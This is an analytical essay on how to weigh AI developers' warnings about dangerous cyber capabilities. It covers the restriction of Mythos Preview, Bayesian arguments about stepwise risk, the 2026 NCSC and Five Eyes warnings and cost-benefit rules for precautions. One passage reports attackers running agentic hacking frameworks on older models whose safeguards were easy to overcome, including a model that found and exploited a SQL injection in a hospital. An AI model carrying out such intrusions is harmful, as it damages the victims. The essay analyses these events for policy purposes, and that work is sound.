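Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. This is good advice if a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real. Suppose it would issue one 90 per cent of the time for a dangerous model and 60 per cent of the time for a harmless one. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was dangerous should raise that only to 27 per cent after hearing the warning.

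But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Newport had asked for independent evidence, and later tests on ExploitBench and AISI's ranges showed a large gain in building exploits and carrying out long attacks. This went against part of his case, that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. CyberGym, the benchmark he relied on, was nearly saturated.

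His evidence about cheap models was also weaker than it looked. A reader pointed out that two of the reports he cited, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from Stanislav Fort, described the same experiment, in which Fort had shown the models the flawed code.

Newport's point that the ability was old is a reason not to be surprised by it, but the model could still have been dangerous, because an old ability can do more harm once it becomes reliable. His criticism of Friedman is stronger, because a 4.4 per cent success rate on a browser without its full defences is far from the power to hack any infrastructure system.

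Altman's charge deserves some caution too, since he runs a competing company that had itself withheld GPT-2. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million in credits to use the model and donating $4 million to open-source security. A commercial motive is still possible, because free credits can win paying customers.

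### Whether harmless steps refute caution

Scott Alexander answers a common complaint about AI warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. The complaint is that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10^23 calculations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and the models turned out to be safe each time, so there is no reason to listen to the next warning.

Alexander compares this to a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 milligrams and then 500, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The earlier warnings were not failed predictions, because the doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

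This argument applies only to risks that grow with each step. Alexander contrasts the drug example with the case of someone who warns before every election that the winning party will end democracy. There is no reason for that danger to rise each time, so the forecaster should lose credibility as elections pass without it happening, and should lose it quickly if the warnings were confident.

Alexander assumes that AI will become dangerous eventually. He would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. Many sceptics reject that assumption, at least for the kinds of AI that companies now build.

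Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the next ten levels of AI ability is dangerous. Otherwise, the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the ten, so the chance is 5 per cent for each level. Imagine 200 possible worlds that match these odds. In 100 of them no level is dangerous, in ten the danger begins at level one, in another ten at level two, and so on. Each time a level proves safe, we can rule out ten worlds. After nine safe levels, 110 worlds remain. The last level is dangerous in ten of them, so its chance of being dangerous is now about 9 per cent.

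| Levels that have proved safe | Chance that the next level is dangerous | Chance that any of the ten is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 41% |
| 5 | 7% | 33% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Every safe level is evidence against there being any danger, as the sceptics say, and by the end the chance that a danger exists has fallen from 50 to 9 per cent. But Alexander is also right that the next step has not become safer. Its risk has almost doubled, because fewer levels remain at which the danger could appear.

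The result depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Starting chance that one of the ten levels is dangerous | Risk at level 1 | Risk at level 6, after five safe levels | Risk at level 10, after nine safe levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Someone who is sure that one of ten steps will reach a dangerous level, as with a drug dose, should be certain after nine safe steps that the tenth will be harmful. If they had started out thinking there was only a 10 per cent chance that such a level existed, the nine safe steps would barely change their estimate of the risk of the next one.

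The assumption of equal chances matters too. Suppose a forecaster thought that any danger would probably appear early, with half of its probability on the first level, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. The risk at the next level would then fall from 25 per cent at the start to under 6 per cent after three safe levels. People who confidently expected early disasters should therefore lower their estimates more than people who said they had no idea when the danger would come.

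It is also harder to tell whether a level was safe with AI than with the drug. The patient lives or dies, but a dangerous model may cause no visible harm, because attackers may need months to put it to use or the developer may restrict it. Suppose every level after the first dangerous one is also dangerous, but each dangerous level has only a 50 per cent chance of causing visible harm before the next model arrives. After nine quiet levels, the chance that the tenth is dangerous is about 17 per cent instead of 9. In half of those cases, an earlier level was already dangerous and nobody noticed.

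### What followed the warnings of 2026

The cyber warnings of 2026 are a useful test case because officials kept reporting on what followed. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations earlier in the year to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI found more flaws. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a broader warning.

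| Date in 2026 | Warning or observation |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The Five Eyes agencies warn that AI will transform both attack and defence within months |
| 22 September | Software makers are issuing patches at record rates, but attacks have not risen comparably |
| 3 November | The NCSC's chief executive warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents; experts have still not seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws |
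| 24 November | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says of this transformation, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies expected faster, larger and more sophisticated attacks, but gave no figures. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like those of the restricted models to be publicly available within the year, which is more specific than anything in the statement. The statement's vaguer forecast is harder to prove wrong, so it deserves less credit if it comes true.

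The forecast of a wave of patches was right. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

The attacks took longer to show up. On 3 November, the latest expert observations would have supported calling the June warning a false alarm. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September. The two assessments may differ partly because they defined a rise differently, since attacks can increase markedly without keeping pace with the discovery of flaws. But victims also need time to notice and report break-ins, so early records may show fewer attacks than took place.

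Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which security professionals had built for authorised tests. These programs scanned everything a victim had connected to the internet and tried one weakness after another. The results ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems. According to Martin, the most prominent framework was Artex. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups had adopted it.

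These frameworks often ran on cheap open models, or on closed models that attackers reached through illegal resellers. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI, said many of them used older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how to look. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which let it send its own commands to a database. Security specialists have known about this kind of flaw since the 1990s.

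These attacks support the June warning about speed and scale, and they are evidence against the view that AI would make no practical difference. They support the April warnings much less, because Anthropic's main claim was about unknown flaws and the autumn attackers exploited known ones. Friedman's prediction remains untested, because it was about what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview became widely available, and none had.

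The attacks also fit part of the sceptics' case. Newport had accepted that language models in general were a serious security concern and doubted only that Mythos Preview changed much. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. People who focused on the newest model could easily have missed the danger from older models that more attackers had access to.

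Nobody can tell from these events whether restricting Mythos Preview prevented something worse, because that depends on what attackers would have done with the system. The size of the rise is also unclear, since neither Johnson nor Martin gives a count of incidents.

The next warnings will be easier to check. In its annual report, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A forecast that gives a date and a recognisable event can be shown to be wrong, so getting it right can earn the forecaster some trust.

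### When a precaution is worth its cost

People usually have to act before they know whether a warning is a false alarm. A precaution pays, on average, when

p × L × s > C,

where p is the probability of the harm without the precaution, L is the size of the harm, s is the share of it that the precaution would prevent, and C is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of leading to $20 billion of damage, and a $200 million precaution would prevent 30 per cent of that damage, or $6 billion. The expected saving is 0.05 × $6 billion = $300 million, so the precaution is worth taking. It would not be worth taking if the chance of damage were below about 3.3 per cent ($200 million ÷ $6 billion).

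At a 5 per cent risk, 19 out of 20 such precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. Taking all 20 would cost $4 billion and save $6 billion on average. A sound policy against rare disasters should therefore produce many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and listing them does not refute it. Critics would have to show that the probability was never as high as 5 per cent, that the precaution would not have worked, or that a cheaper one would have done as well.

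In the example with ten levels, someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50 per cent would find this precaution worthwhile at every level, because the risk rises from 5 to 9 per cent. Someone who initially put it at 10 per cent would never find the precaution worthwhile, because the risk stays at about 1 per cent. Even if they agreed about every model released so far, they could disagree about the next one.

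A decision to take a precaution should account for how it will affect people's response to later warnings. If people prepare for ten disasters and none arrives, they may ignore the eleventh warning, even if preparing was reasonable each time. Stating a probability with each warning makes this less likely, because the public can then see that a disaster with a 5 per cent chance of happening usually won't happen.

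Some precautions are worth taking even for people who doubt the warning. The Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit access to critical systems and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this advice was new. These measures also stop ordinary attacks, so they can be worth the expense even if AI adds little to the danger. Withholding a model from the public is much more expensive, so it needs better evidence.

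### Restricting a model to selected partners

The rule for precautions also applies to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. But such a restriction prevents little harm once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

In another invented example, a public release would cause an average of $100 million of extra damage a month, and restricting the model prevents 60 per cent of that. The restriction costs the people who can't use the model a total of $40 million a month. The developer keeps the restriction in place for six months, but it stops preventing any harm as soon as someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

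| Open-weight model arrives after | Harm prevented | Cost over six months | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $120 million | $240 million | −$120 million |
| 4 months | $240 million | $240 million | None |
| 6 months | $360 million | $240 million | $120 million |

If the developer instead lifts the restriction when the open model appears, it comes out ahead in all three cases, by $40 million, $80 million and $120 million. A restriction's end date can therefore matter as much as the decision to impose it.

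AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, which suggests a useful but short delay. Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench in July is consistent with that. A competitor's closed model can also shorten the delay, though less completely, because its developer can still monitor customers and close their accounts.

A delay has lasting value if defenders use it to fix software, since a fixed flaw stays fixed after attackers catch up. But the growing backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software suggests that many maintainers had too few people to use the extra time.

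The NCSC gives a reason for delay anyway. It predicts in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, thinks AI helps attackers more for now. If both are right, the danger is greatest in the near future, and a delay that pushes some attacks past that period is more useful than its length alone suggests.

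Much of the harm from restricting access falls on the people who lose it. A hospital or small software company outside the programme faces the same attackers as Apple, with fewer staff and without the best tool for finding its own flaws. A restriction that keeps out many defenders but few determined attackers could even increase the total harm. Outside researchers also can't check the developer's claims, which was one of Newport's complaints. Altman's worry about concentrating AI in a few hands also applies, since a private company chose which organisations got access.

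Anthropic reduced some of these drawbacks in June by releasing Claude Fable 5, which gave the public the new general ability without the full hacking ability. This kept most of the protection and solved much of the problem for people uninterested in security work. It did not help defenders outside the programme, who still needed a way to prove that they could be trusted with more hacking ability.

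On this evidence, the restriction was reasonable in its first months. The outside tests confirmed a real gain in building exploits, no open-weight model had yet matched it, and the partners were using the time. The case for restricting the whole model was weaker by June, when Anthropic could withhold only the dangerous part.

### How developers set their thresholds

In their safety frameworks, developers try to decide on precautions before a model exists. They base the thresholds on what a model can do, because waiting for observed harm would mean acting too late.

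Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" and runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

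These thresholds stand in for the probability and size of the harm, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the expected loss of money or lives each time. A company that sets its threshold early also can't adjust it as easily when a profitable launch is at stake. But a capability threshold doesn't measure the other half of the rule, which is how much harm a precaution would prevent and what it would cost. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by letting the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

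A threshold for action can also be set too low, as with the proposal to audit models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Ability is a better basis for a threshold, but it is harder to measure, so people may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold when they have to decide whether to act. For example, they could disagree about whether AISI's Zero Energy range counts as a hardened target.

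Whether a model crosses a threshold does not determine what its developer will do. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its own policy did not require it to, while OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it with tighter safeguards. Outsiders could judge such decisions more easily if developers named in advance the tests they would use to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the result that would lead them to lift each restriction.
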